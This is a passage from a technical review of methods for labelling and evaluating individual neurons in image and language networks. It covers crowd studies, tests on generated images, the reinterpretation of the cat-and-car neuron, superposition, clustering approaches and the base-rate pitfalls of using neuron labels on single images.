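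$$\|w^{\top}P - q^{\top}\|^2 + \lambda R(w).$$

The first term measures the error of the predicted activations on all images, whether they activate the neuron weakly or strongly. The second penalises large weights and pushes most of them to zero. The result still tends to contain too many concepts to read, so a second search builds a short list. At each step it tries the ten remaining concepts with the highest weights and adds the one that improves the prediction most. It stops when the improvement becomes too small or the list reaches ten concepts.

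The predicted activation for a new image is

$$s(x) = \sum_i w_i\, P(c_i \mid x).$$

Suppose a neuron has the explanation "3 × ski + 1 × dog". A photograph that shows skis with a probability of 0.9 and no dog gets a prediction of 2.7. One that shows a dog with a probability of 0.9 and no skis gets 0.9. The weights can describe a neuron that responds strongly to one thing and moderately to another, which a label based on the top images would miss.

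On 10,000 ImageNet photographs not used for fitting, Linear Explanations' predictions for ResNet-50 had an average correlation of 0.377 with the real activations, compared with 0.187 for CLIP-Dissect and 0.124 for Network Dissection. On a version of OpenAI's ablation score, where 1 is perfect, Linear Explanations scored 0.073, more than three times CLIP-Dissect's 0.022, but it still captured very little of the neuron's effect.

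These scores favour Linear Explanations in two ways. Linear Explanations can use several concepts where CLIP-Dissect uses one. It also uses a SigLIP model to help write its explanations, and the test uses a different SigLIP model to identify which concepts are present in the images, so the two models may make similar mistakes. The version that used human labels instead of SigLIP still had a correlation of 0.292, so shared mistakes can't account for the whole lead.

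### A thousand labels judged by a crowd

Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Top Activations*, replaced the automatic judge with people. They studied the fourth block of ResNet-50 and an MLP layer near the end of ViT-B/16, both trained on ImageNet. An automatic comparison narrowed earlier methods to five: Linear Explanations, CLIP-Dissect, INVERT, DnD (in which a language model summarises descriptions of the top images) and MAIA (a language model agent that designs its own experiments on a neuron). Each method gave one label to each of 100 random neurons per network, for 1,000 neuron-label pairs in total. Linear Explanations was limited to one concept per label, so it had no advantage in length.

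Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk saw a label and 15 images at a time and selected the images that fitted the label. Calculating a correlation this way is expensive because workers must judge every image. Judging the 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set would cost about $600 for a single pair. Random samples are cheaper but contain few useful images. A random sample of 180 from the collection in the dog example would include only about two dogs.

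The researchers therefore chose images that were likely to affect the correlation most. These are mainly images with unusually high activations that also seem to fit the label, according to SigLIP. If $q^{\text{siglip}}$ is the distribution that favours such images and $p$ gives every image the same chance, they sampled from

$$q(x) = 0.8\, q^{\text{siglip}}(x) + 0.2\, p(x).$$

Each image then had the weight $p(x)/q(x)$, which kept the estimate unbiased. For example, an image that was ten times as likely to be chosen as under random sampling counted a tenth as much. Sampling this way reduced the number of images needed by a factor of about 13.

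Workers were also wrong about 23% of the time, which matters a great deal for rare concepts. With three raters per image, a majority vote treats two votes out of three as proof that the concept is present. The researchers used Bayes' rule instead. Suppose they expect a concept in 5% of images. If all three raters say yes, the probability that it is present is

$$\frac{0.77^3 \times 0.05}{0.77^3 \times 0.05 + 0.23^3 \times 0.95} \approx 0.66.$$

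If only two say yes, the probability is about 0.15. The starting probability can be the same for every image, as here, or come from SigLIP. Combining votes this way cut the number of ratings needed to about a third.

With 180 images per neuron and three raters per image, the whole study cost $2,160. Random sampling and majority votes would have cost about $90,000 for the same accuracy. These are the average correlations, with both kinds of starting probability:

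| Method | ResNet-50, SigLIP start | ViT-B/16, SigLIP start | ResNet-50, equal start | ViT-B/16, equal start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | 0.180 | 0.245 | 0.126 | 0.102 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.136 | 0.157 | 0.102 | 0.093 |
| INVERT | 0.147 | 0.117 | 0.098 | 0.064 |
| DnD | 0.118 | 0.090 | 0.101 | 0.069 |
| MAIA | 0.099 | 0.126 | 0.088 | 0.056 |

Linear Explanations came first in every column. *Beyond Top Activations* says this is likely because it was the only one of the five methods optimised for the whole range of activations. DnD and MAIA concentrate on strongly activating images and often produce labels that are too specific. Their labels also varied more in quality. MAIA's "Vibrant Green Elements in Nature" was the best label for one ResNet-50 neuron, but for others it returned "Undetermined Selectivity". MAIA took roughly 255 hours to label a ResNet-50 layer, compared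 with one hour for Linear Explanations and five minutes for CLIP-Dissect.

The size of the lead is less certain than the order of the methods. With SigLIP's starting probabilities, Linear Explanations was significantly better than every other method. But Linear Explanations also used SigLIP to choose its labels, so this version of the score may favour it. With equal starting probabilities, so that only the votes determine whether a concept is counted as present, its lead over CLIP-Dissect was not statistically significant in either network. Members of the team had developed three of the five methods, including the top two. The third, DnD, did rather poorly, so this connection doesn't seem to have helped it.

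Another limitation is that the raters had no special training. Experts might reach different conclusions about labels that require knowledge, such as the name of a rare bird, so a crowd study can favour simple labels over more exact ones. The raters' agreement was 0.27 for ResNet-50 and 0.19 for ViT-B/16, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Three of the researchers reached 0.77 when they rated images in a preliminary test. Bayes' rule can correct for random errors, but it can't help much if most raters don't know what a word means.

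The study also covers only late layers of two networks trained on the same photographs. Network Dissection might have done better in earlier layers, where Broden's colours and textures are more useful. Methods based on language models might do better on sparse autoencoder features, which are often easier to describe from their strongest examples. All the scores concern what activates a neuron, so they can't show which labels best explain its effect on the output.

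Even the best average correlation was only about 0.2, which accounts for just 4% of the variation in activation. Some of the shortfall is unavoidable. A yes-or-no label can't predict that one dog will activate a neuron twice as strongly as another, and rating errors lower the scores further. Many of the neurons also seem to have no simple description. One in ResNet-50, for example, responded to both trains and invertebrates. ViT-B/16 had a few much clearer neurons, including one for ibexes and mountain goats whose label had a correlation above 0.5.

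### Testing labels on generated images

Dreyer and colleagues and Bouanani and colleagues tested labels on generated pictures. Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024), in *CoSy*, had already turned this approach into a standard benchmark. They compare the neuron's activations on the generated pictures, $A_1$, which usually come from Stable Diffusion XL, with its activations on ordinary photographs, $A_0$:

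$$\mathrm{AUC} = \frac{\sum_{a \in A_0} \sum_{b \in A_1} [a < b]}{|A_0|\,|A_1|}.$$

One score is the share of all pairs in which the generated picture activates the neuron more than the photograph does, so a useless label gets about 0.5. Another is the difference in average activation between the generated pictures and the photographs, in standard deviations of the activations on the photographs.

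The benchmark works well when the right answer is known. For neurons in the last layer of four classifiers, the correct class name had an average AUC of 0.98 or 0.99, while random names had 0.44 to 0.49. In the second-to-last layer of an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50, INVERT scored 0.96 and CLIP-Dissect 0.95, but MILAN, the captioning method from *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, scored 0.44. MILAN's labels included "white areas", "similar patterns" and "nothing", which are hard to depict in an image.

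INVERT and CLIP-Dissect look almost perfect here, although their labels had correlations of only about 0.1 to 0.15 in the crowd study. This gap comes mainly from how CoSy calculates AUC, rather than from the different samples of neurons. CoSy uses the inverse AUC from the sanity checks, which doesn't penalise labels that are too narrow. In the dog example, generated poodles would all activate the neuron, so "poodle" would get an AUC of 0.99. If generated dogs activate the neuron as often as real ones, "dog" would get only 0.825. Oikarinen and colleagues argue that this bias affects any evaluation based only on generated images, because images generated from a label can't show what else activates the neuron.

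The ranking of methods can depend on the score. *LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) compared four methods on six networks. DnD came last on CoSy's AUC but second on correlation with real images, even though a bug in its code affected its results for the transformers. The paper's own method, also called LINE, came first on both measures. In LINE, a language model proposes a label, an image generator draws it, and the resulting activations guide the next proposal. For one neuron, the proposals moved from "pool table" and "dumbbell" to "weightlifting".

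LINE uses the same image generator as CoSy, so its average AUC of 0.95 partly reflects a match between the method and the test. When Zaigrajew and colleagues gave LINE a different generator, its AUC fell but stayed above those of the other methods. Its correlation with real images hardly changed. Their main comparison doesn't include Linear Explanations, so it doesn't show whether LINE or Linear Explanations is better.

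### Select, hypothesise and verify

Most labelling methods give every neuron a label, even if the images that activate it most have nothing in common. In *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (March 2026), Ji, Hu and colleagues proposed a method that can reject both neurons and labels.

The selection step keeps a neuron only if the ratio of its 99th-percentile activation to its median activation exceeds a threshold of 10. A neuron that activates almost as strongly on ordinary images as on its top images probably isn't selective. For each remaining neuron, the method takes the top 20 images, crops them to the most active region and groups similar crops. It then uses a CLIP model to suggest two labels for each group, so a polysemantic neuron can get several.

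To verify a label, the method generates pictures of it and calculates the activation rate, which is the share of pictures that activate the neuron more than 99% of the real images do:

$$\mathrm{AR} = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{j=1}^{m} [a(x_j) > T].$$

Here $x_1, \dots, x_m$ are the generated pictures and $T$ is the 99th percentile on the probe dataset. For one neuron in ResNet-18, the candidate label "small round beards" had an activation rate of 0.26 and "curly dense coat" had a rate of 0.98, which strongly favours the second label.

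For ResNet-50, the labels from Ji and colleagues' method had an average activation rate of 86.3%, compared with 57.9% for CLIP-Dissect and 51.5% for DnD. They describe this as an improvement by a factor of about 1.5. The comparison isn't fair, because their method discards every label whose activation rate is below the average and then recalculates the average from the rest, while CLIP-Dissect's average still includes its worst labels. If four labels have rates of 0.9, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.3, dropping the last two raises the average from 0.6 to 0.85 without improving any label.

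Without the verification step, the method's activation rate was 72.9%, still well above CLIP-Dissect's, but the selection step had already removed the neurons without a clear preference. In the last layer, where the correct labels are known, the two methods were nearly equal. The average similarity between the suggested label and the true class name was 0.791 for the new method and 0.794 for the better version of CLIP-Dissect. The new method's advantage may come from leaving neurons unlabelled when no label fits, which is useful, rather than from writing better labels. The activation rate is also a form of precision, so "poodle" would get a perfect score on it too.

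All tests with generated images depend on the generator accurately depicting what the label describes. Ji and colleagues tried their method on a network trained with satellite images, and the generated pictures differed from real aerial views in perspective and texture. Their method's activation rate was 75.5%, compared with 84.4% for a network trained on ordinary scenes, while CLIP-Dissect's rate fell from 56.9% to 43.2%. In fields such as satellite and medical imaging, a low score may mean either that the label is wrong or that the generated picture is inaccurate.

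The opposite error, accepting a wrong label, is harder to notice. A generated picture of a snowmobile will almost certainly contain snow, so the label "snowmobile" could seem correct for a neuron that responds only to snow. Removing an object from a real photograph avoids this mistake. Zaigrajew and colleagues used an image-editing model to remove a volcano from one photograph and a steam train from another, and the activations of the neurons with those labels fell almost to zero. But the editing model sometimes left the object in place or added artefacts, so someone still has to check the edited pictures.

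## The cat-and-car neuron and its 2026 rereading

Some neurons have top images that seem unrelated, like the one in ResNet-50 that responded to both trains and invertebrates. The best-known case is 4e:55, a neuron in Google's 2014 image network InceptionV1 (GoogLeNet), whose top images show cats' faces and the fronts of cars. In the 2020 article *Zoom In*, Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and others presented it as an example of a network using one neuron for unrelated concepts. In October 2026 Cammarata, by then at the AI startup Goodfire, argued that they had misread it and that the cats and cars share a V shape.

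### Superposition

The 2020 interpretation relies on superposition, in which each concept has a direction in activation space instead of its own neuron, and there are more directions than neurons. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* explains that if every neuron stood for one concept, a network with 1,000 neurons could represent at most 1,000 concepts. It would probably represent far fewer, since recognising dogs alone takes many smaller concepts.

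Suppose concept $i$ is present with strength $f_i$ and has the direction $d_i$, a list of weights of length 1. The layer's activations are then

$$a = \sum_i f_i\, d_i,$$

and a later layer can measure concept $j$ by multiplying $a$ with $d_j$:

$$\langle a, d_j \rangle = f_j + \sum_{i \neq j} f_i\, \langle d_i, d_j \rangle.$$

The last sum is interference from the other concepts. It would be zero if all the directions were perpendicular, but a layer with $n$ neurons can have only $n$ perpendicular directions. With more concepts than that, interference stays small only if the directions are nearly perpendicular and few concepts occur at once.

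The blog post gives an example with two neurons and five concepts, including a dog, an apple and a heart. If the five directions are 72 degrees apart, in that order, and "dog" lies along the first neuron's axis, a dog on its own measures 1 for "dog", 0.31 for the two neighbouring concepts and −0.81 for the other two. A threshold of 0.5 therefore identifies it correctly. When a dog and a heart occur together, "dog" and "heart" each measure only 0.19, while "apple", whose direction lies between theirs, measures 0.62. The same threshold would wrongly identify the pair as an apple, but this does little harm if dogs and hearts rarely occur together. The second neuron has an activation of 0.95 for apples and 0.59 for hearts, so it responds to two unrelated concepts.

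On this view, it hardly matters which concepts share a neuron, as long as they rarely interfere. Cats could share one with cars or with teapots, and a researcher would learn almost nothing from knowing which. Many researchers therefore gave up on interpreting individual neurons and turned to sparse autoencoders.

However, a neuron can be polysemantic without superposition. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* points out that polysemanticity is an observation and superposition is one explanation of it. For instance, rotating the lamp and grass channels by 45 degrees gave a score that mixed both concepts, although there were as many channels as concepts. So even if cats and cars had nothing in common, the top images of 4e:55 would be only indirect evidence of superposition.

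### The V shape

Cammarata published his new interpretation in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* on 15 October 2026. He describes opening a grid of images he had seen hundreds of times and asking for the first time what one thing they might show. The answer seemed obvious almost at once. A cat's face is pointed, and so is the front of a car seen at an angle. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the passage at length in *I Can See Everything*.

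Other images that fit this description also activate the neuron, including the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, according to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* adds fox faces and V-shaped flames. Round shapes suppress the neuron, and Hindustan Times mentions a dobermann's face and a snail's shell as images that don't activate it. On 30 October Cammarata revised the essay to clarify that 4e:55 still detects cats and cars, with the V shape as their common feature. This is a weaker claim than saying the neuron is simply a V detector.

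Cammarata now counts more than a hundred neurons in InceptionV1 that detect a pose shared by cars, dogs and other objects. This also affects the interpretation of the other main example in *Zoom In* (2020), a circuit in which a car detector seemed to spread its output over several dog neurons. *Zoom In* took this to mean that the network was storing "car" in a combination of neurons, from which later layers could recover it. Cammarata says that no later neuron uses that combination, and that to his knowledge nobody has published a second circuit of the same kind. If the "dog" neurons respond to poses that dogs and cars share, a car detector is an ordinary input for them.

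He attributes most of the remaining polysemanticity to what he calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron acquires related meanings during training. One neuron in a language model first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last stages would find the combination arbitrary.

Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 with more recent architectural improvements but the same size and training data. He had originally found almost no interpretable neurons in its last layer, and now considers 99–100% of them easy to interpret. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Under superposition, a smaller network should combine more unrelated concepts, but he found that its neurons covered broader concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car. This is a better argument against superposition than one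 reinterpreted neuron, although it depends on his judgement of what is easy to interpret. In Zimmermann and colleagues' automated test, by contrast, the original GoogLeNet had the highest average score of any network.

### What the percentages count

The essay became famous mainly for its figures on language models, which people often compare with the 1.7% from OpenAI's 2023 labelling project:

| Figure | Network | What counts |
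|---|---|---|
| 1.7% (2023) | GPT-2 XL, all 307,200 neurons | GPT-4's label predicts the activations well enough |
| About 70% (2026) | GPT-2 XL, 500 random neurons | The neuron has one main meaning |
| About 90% (2026) | Qwen3-32B, preliminary audit | A pole has one main job, often with small related offshoots |

In Qwen3-32B, about 7% of poles (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activations) had two related functions, and 2–4% remained unexplained.

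Mowshowitz notes that the 1.7% and 90% figures are not directly comparable. GPT-2 XL was the same network in 2023 and 2026, so its rise from 1.7% to 70% must come from better tools and a different criterion. In 2023 a clear neuron could fail because of a poor label or poor predictions, while in 2026 it only needed one main meaning to pass. Sampling error matters much less, at about four percentage points either way for 500 neurons.

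The 90% figure also counts a neuron's positive and negative poles separately. A neuron whose positive activations all concerned birds and whose negative ones all concerned tax law would count as two poles that each respond to one topic, although most people would call the neuron polysemantic. Choi and colleagues also described the two extremes separately for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, so the choice is not unusual, but it makes a high percentage easier to reach.

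Cammarata discusses some of these problems in a footnote. The result depends on whether weaker activations are counted. For example, a neuron for the *Titanic* responds more weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, and a neuron for Donald Trump responds weakly to MAGA hats. When he considered only strong activations in the small samples he had examined more closely, about 97% of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures. Some apparent second meanings came from the tools. The *Titanic* neuron often activated because the next word was going to be "boat", which the auditing tool missed because it used only earlier words. He included the overall percentage partly because early readers of the essay felt lost without one, and he advises against treating it as precise.

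### Objections and replies

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". IBTimes UK reports that he finds the essay's definition of a single-meaning neuron too loose and that several of its examples still look polysemantic to him. Cammarata partly anticipates this objection in the essay, writing that where one draws the line between one meaning and several matters less than why several things share a neuron. If there is a reason, researchers can learn something about the network from the combination, whether they call it one meaning or three. But that reply also makes the 90% figure less important, because the figure depends on where one draws the line.

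Nanda's second objection is that researchers may understand some of what a neuron does without being able to guarantee that they have found everything. His example in Hindustan Times is a neuron for pointed objects that could be part of a plan to take over the world when it activates together with a neuron for socks. He also thinks a full understanding has to explain how neurons work together in circuits.

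MIT Technology Review reported on the dispute on 19 October, and *Media Monitor* (2026) summarizes the main reactions. Chris Potts of Stanford considered the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's inner workings. Cammarata agreed that some people had taken his claims too far and said it was still an open question how much combinations of neurons matter.

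Researchers can't answer that question from top-ranked examples. In the layer with five concepts and two neurons, the first neuron has an activation of 1 for dogs and at most 0.31 for anything else. Its strongest examples would all be dogs, so an audit would assign its positive pole one main job. But the layer is in superposition, and identifying an apple depends partly on the neuron's weak activation of 0.31. To rule out such cases, researchers have to check whether weak activations matter.

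Goodfire's companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 10 November 2026), tested this on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parts for each token. The researchers switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in these parts each time the model ran. The model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose by only 2.9%. This suggests weak activations carry little of what the model needs for ordinary text, though an average can hide serious damage to rare concepts.

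Even a neuron's strong activations far outnumber the examples used to label it. Tigges and colleagues attribute most of a neuron's influence to activations above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. In a corpus of 10 billion tokens, the top 3% alone would be 300 million tokens, while a label is usually based on 10 to 20 excerpts.

### Testing whether a common feature is real

People are good at finding a theme in almost any set of pictures. To show that the V shape is more than a story fitted to the top images, somebody has to use it to predict activations on images that played no part in suggesting it. The most useful images are those on which the competing descriptions disagree:

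| New image | V shape alone | Any cat or car | Only cats and cars with a V shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointed front of a car | High | High | High |
| Corner of a pool table | High | Low | Low |
| Cat curled into a ball | Low | High | Low |
| Round clock | Low | Low | Low |

The pool table counts against both alternatives if it activates the neuron nearly as strongly as a car does. If it reaches only a tenth of that activation, the V shape explains little of why cats and cars rank so high. The suppression by round shapes is also good evidence for the V shape, because a "cats or cars" description wouldn't predict it. Cats' legs are harder to fit to this reading, since they were part of the 2020 description of the neuron but don't immediately suggest a V.

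Individual examples can't show how often the prediction fails. A description that covers both cats and cars has to be broader than either, so it will almost inevitably fit the top images better, but its precision may be low. Suppose 2,000 of 10,000 photographs contain a prominent V, for example in roofs, collars or road signs, and the neuron activates on 100 of those 2,000. The label "V shape" then has a precision of 5%, the same as "animal" for the neuron that responded only to dogs. In a fair test, researchers would choose photographs with and without a V before anyone looked at their activations.

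One could also test how easily people find a common feature where there is none, by mixing the top images of two unrelated neurons and asking for a single description of the set. If people produced something as convincing as "V shape" for most of these mixtures, the description of 4e:55 would be much less credible. Bolukbasi and colleagues used randomly drawn sentences for the same purpose.

Sometimes the shared feature is easier to check. Cammarata found a neuron in a large language model that responded mostly to "pr", but also to encoded strings in web addresses and to some Bengali. When he decoded the strings, they contained "pr" words. Anyone can confirm this by decoding them, while two people may disagree about whether a cat's face is a V.

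Tigges and colleagues made such predictions systematically for their language model. Research agents experimented on neurons and wrote descriptions, which other models then used in several tests. Using only the description, a model could tell text that activates a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. For strong activations, predictions for each token repaired 73% of the repairable damage from switching the neuron off. Models also used the descriptions to write texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in 10 billion tokens of existing text.

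These results are far better than those for most of the 2023 labels, but some of the tests are easier than others. Random text rarely contains anything close to a neuron's meaning, so a much too broad description can still score high accuracy. Newly written text, like generated images, can't show what else activates the neuron. Repairing the damage is a harder test because errors in the predicted activations affect the model's output. None of these results are about 4e:55, which is in an image network. The companion paper also acknowledges that some neurons really are polysemantic.

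### PURE: grouping images by the neurons below

Another way to deal with a mixed set of reference samples is to divide it. Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues (2024), in *PURE*, group a neuron's top images by how the network arrived at the high activation. (Dreyer also led the work on SemanticLens.) They take the 100 images that activate neuron $k$ most and calculate how much each neuron $i$ in the layer below contributed:

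$$R_i = A_i\, \frac{\partial A_k}{\partial A_i}.$$

$A_i$ is the lower neuron's activation, and the fraction is how much $A_k$ changes when $A_i$ rises slightly. Each image now has a list of contributions, and k-means clustering divides these lists into a chosen number of groups. Each group serves as a separate "virtual" neuron with its own reference samples. A new image belongs to the group whose average list is closest to its own list.

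One of the neurons in the paper responds to both hairy dogs and mazes. Suppose it adds the activations of a lower neuron for fur and another for straight lines. A dog image might give the contributions (5, 0) and a maze image (0, 5). Both activations are 5, but the contributions are clearly different, so the images go into separate groups. If both images had activated a single lower neuron for some shared pattern, their contributions would have been alike.

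This suggests checking whether cats and cars activate 4e:55 through the same lower neurons. If they do, a shared feature becomes much more plausible. If they don't, the result would be harder to interpret, because one lower neuron might detect pointed faces and another pointed cars, and the V shape could still be what they have in common.

Dreyer and colleagues applied PURE to the second-to-last layer of three ResNets. In ResNet-50, it split one neuron into a part for printed letters and a part for orcas, and another into a part for badgers and a part for hot dogs with ketchup and mustard. Most neurons already had a fairly consistent meaning, and only a few hundred of the 2,048 became much more consistent when split in two.

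To test the groups, they cropped each image to the relevant part and used CLIP to measure how similar the crops were. In a good grouping, crops resemble others in their own group and differ from those in other groups. PURE separated the crops better than an earlier method that groups images by all the activations in the layer, and almost as well as grouping the crops directly with DINOv2. This held for all three networks and for two to five groups.

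The earlier method does worse because a layer's activations reflect everything in the picture. Two photographs may both activate a neuron that responds to vegetation on the horizon, yet have very different layer activations because one contains an airplane and the other a boat. PURE considers only what contributed to the neuron's activation. It works less well when many of the top images belong to one ImageNet class, because their contributions are so similar that they form a separate group. K-means also returns however many groups the user specifies, so getting two groups is not evidence that the neuron has two meanings.

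Two years before Cammarata's essay, Dreyer and colleagues described a case much like 4e:55. Neuron 271 in ResNet-50 responds to dogs' ears and toy windmills, and they think the common element is a triangular shape. CLIP puts the dogs and the windmills in separate groups, so a method would score worse for recognising the shared triangle. Dreyer and colleagues ask whether the groups should follow what looks different to people or what is different for the network.

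### NeuronScope: several descriptions for one neuron

*NeuronScope* divides written descriptions rather than samples. GPT-4o first writes broad descriptions of texts that strongly activate a neuron in a language model, mentioning every plausible pattern. It then splits these descriptions into statements with one condition each, such as "activates when the '#' symbol appears in comments". Another model turns the statements into vectors, and a clustering algorithm groups similar ones without a preset number of groups. The most central statement in each group becomes the starting point for a refined label.

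In the refinement step, GPT-4o sees earlier versions of the label with their scores and writes eight new candidates, up to five times. The score is the same kind of correlation as in OpenAI's 2023 project. The table shows the range of averages across four layers of each model:

| Model | Score before refinement | Score after refinement | Meanings per neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.33–0.46 | 0.39–0.52 | 4.5–5.5 |
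| Gemma-2-2B | 0.45–0.60 | 0.55–0.66 | 2.2–2.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.46–0.49 | 0.56–0.59 | 2.3–2.4 |

Refinement improved the scores by 0.05 to 0.10 in every layer, with little further gain after five rounds. But this comparison is between NeuronScope with and without refinement, so it doesn't show whether several labels predict activations better than one good label would. Some of the gain may also be luck, because the method keeps the highest-scoring of many candidates.

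The number of meanings seems to contradict Cammarata's audits. Part of the difference comes from the choice of neurons. NeuronScope studied the 200 in each layer that activated most often, and these may well have broader roles than most. Qwen3-32B is also eight times the size of Qwen3-4B. But much of the difference probably comes from how the method counts meanings.

Choi and colleagues' single label for neuron 12085 in layer 5 of Llama describes the names of certain American cities, including Corvallis, Pullman and Rolla, often near a mention of a university. NeuronScope gives the same neuron three meanings: the word "Rolla", towns known for a notable institution, and any town in the world. Rolla is a town with a university, so each meaning includes the one before it, and a person could reasonably see them as one meaning described at three levels of breadth. Splitting can also lose meanings.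 One of the first descriptions of neuron 8893 in the same layer was about words such as "calculate" and "compute", but all six final labels concern symbols, comments and errors in program code.

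## From a neuron's examples to concept labels on single inputs

However many meanings a label gives a neuron, it describes the neuron's behaviour across a whole dataset. Somebody who wants to remove all the X-rays with pacemakers from a collection needs sample-level annotations, which record for each image whether a concept is present or whether the network used it. It is tempting to read these off the neuron, by writing down "pacemaker" whenever the pacemaker neuron activates. Whether that works depends on what the annotation should record:

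| Question about one image | If the image is a reference sample | If the image is new |
|---|---|---|
| Is the concept present? | A viewer can see it | Somebody has to look, or know how often the neuron is wrong |
| Did the neuron respond? | Yes, strongly, if the ranking used activation | Read the activation |
| Did the network use the neuron? | Yes, if the ranking used relevance and the scores are right | Calculate the relevance or switch the neuron off |

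The answers can differ for the same photograph. A neuron for snowy mountains may fail to respond to a mountain, or may respond to a cloud. All four button filters in VGG-16 responded to a remote control, but one of them hardly affected the classification. For a new image, we can't answer any of these questions from reference samples alone, because they only suggest a name for whatever the neuron responded to.

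### A "snowy mountain" neuron that is usually wrong

Sen Sarma, Akkamahadevi and Hitzler (2025), in *A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN*, labelled the 64 neurons in a late layer of InceptionV3, a successor to GoogLeNet that they had trained to recognise ten kinds of scene. Their method, concept induction, uses logical reasoning to find a description that fits one set of examples and excludes another. For each neuron, the first set, $P$, contains the images that reach at least 80% of its highest activation, and the second, $N$, contains those that reach at most 20%. A program searches a hierarchy of about two million Wikipedia categories for the label with the best coverage:

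$$\text{coverage} = \frac{|Z_1| + |Z_2|}{|P \cup N|}.$$

$Z_1$ contains the images in $P$ that fit the label, and $Z_2$ contains the images in $N$ that don't. Images with activations between 20% and 80% of the maximum are not used to choose the label.

To test a label, Sen Sarma and colleagues searched Google Images for it and ran up to 80 of the results through the network. They considered the label confirmed if at least 80% of these target images activated the neuron. This confirmed the labels of 32 of the 64 neurons. For 29 of those, target images also produced significantly higher activations than other images in a statistical test on further images. Neuron 0, labelled "snowy mountain", responded to 95% of its target images, but also to 52.57% of the images found with other neurons' labels.

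The method evidently counted any activation above zero as a response, although the paper that introduced it, *Understanding CNN Hidden Neuron Activations Using Structured Background Knowledge and Deductive Reasoning* (Dalal, Sarker and colleagues, 2023), gives the threshold as 80% of the neuron's highest activation. In the statistical test of neuron 0, 53.02% of the other images counted as responses, and their median activation was 0.23. If more than half of the images respond, the median image must be one of them, so the threshold can't be above 0.23. A threshold of 80% of the highest activation would be far higher, since the average for snowy mountains alone was 5.58. *Error-margin Analysis for Hidden Neuron Activation Labels* (Dalal, Rayan and Hitzler, 2024) supports this reading, because it lists many of the 2023 percentages again under the heading "above zero".

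Now suppose that 2% of the images in a collection show snowy mountains. Among 10,000 images, 200 show one, and the neuron responds to 190 of those. It also responds to about 5,152 of the other 9,800. The probability that an image with a response shows a snowy mountain is therefore

$$\frac{0.95 \times 0.02}{0.95 \times 0.02 + 0.5257 \times 0.98} = \frac{0.0190}{0.5342} \approx 3.6\%.$$

Labeling every input that triggers a response "snowy mountain" would be wrong for about 96% of those inputs. A response raises the probability of a snowy mountain only from 2% to 3.6%. A missing response is more useful, since it lowers the probability to about 0.2%.

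The result depends on how common the concept is. If 10% of the images showed snowy mountains, about 17% of the responses would be correct. A response multiplies the odds that the concept is present by the ratio of the two response rates, which is only 1.8 for neuron 0. For a concept in 2% of images, the ratio would have to be 49 for half of the responses to be correct. The highest ratio among the 32 confirmed neurons is 3.9, for a neuron labelled "dishwasher", and only 7.4% of its responses would be correct if dishwashers appeared in 2% of images.

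So a good neuron label can be a poor image label. "Snowy mountain" describes what strongly activates neuron 0, since the median activation was 5.99 for target images and 0.23 for the others. But a weak activation doesn't imply that the image contains a mountain.

### Higher thresholds and groups of neurons

One remedy is to require a stronger activation. *Error-margin Analysis* measured how often this prevents false alarms in a similar network. A neuron labelled "buffet" responded to 83.6% of buffet images. It responded to 32.7% of other images if any activation counted, to 12.4% at a threshold of 20% of its maximum, and to 0.8% at 60%.

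Dalal and colleagues conclude that an activation above 20% means the network has detected a buffet, and that this is wrong in at most about 12.4% of cases. That confuses two percentages. The 12.4% is the share of images without a buffet that activate the neuron, whereas the user needs the share of activating images that have no buffet. If buffets appear in 2% of images, and if every buffet image that activated the neuron at all also passed the 20% threshold, the probability of a buffet would be

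$$\frac{0.836 \times 0.02}{0.836 \times 0.02 + 0.124 \times 0.98} \approx 12\%.$$

The detection would thus be wrong in at least 88% of cases. At the 60% threshold, it would be right in up to 67% of cases, which might be useful, but some buffet images would surely fall below the threshold. The false-alarm rate also varied by dataset. In ADE20K, 25.8% of the photographs without a buffet passed the 20% threshold, twice the rate for the Google images.

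Requiring several neurons to be active together also reduces false alarms. Four neurons in that network responded to skyscrapers. Neuron 22 was active for 99.4% of skyscraper images and 54.9% of other images, while all four were active together for 80.6% and 13.1%. If 2% of images contained skyscrapers, 3.6% of the images that activated neuron 22 would show one, compared with 11% of those that activated all four. If the four activations must also exceed 20% of their maximum, the group responds to only 0.9% of other images, but it would again miss some skyscrapers.

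### Heatmaps restricted to one concept

Reliable detection still wouldn't show that the network used the concept. To find that out for a single prediction, Achtibat and colleagues combine three kinds of evidence in a method called Concept Relevance Propagation (CRP):

1. Start layer-wise relevance propagation from the predicted class and rank the channels in a layer by their relevance for this image.
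2. For each of the top channels, make a heatmap that shows only the relevance that passed through that channel.
3. Interpret the channel using its reference samples, which they choose by relevance and crop to the important region.

The restricted heatmap needs only a small change to the backward pass. At the chosen layer, CRP sets the relevance of every channel except $k$ to zero and then continues as usual. In the notation used for the watermark filters, the layer below receives

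$$R_i(x \mid y, k) = \sum_{j \in k} \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j}\, R_j(x \mid y),$$

where $y$ is the predicted class and $j$ runs over the positions in channel $k$. Each unit of relevance passes through exactly one channel of the layer, so the restricted heatmaps add up to the ordinary one:

$$R(x \mid y) = \sum_k R(x \mid y, k).$$

If no relevance is lost on the way, the pixels of each restricted heatmap also add up to the channel's total relevance.

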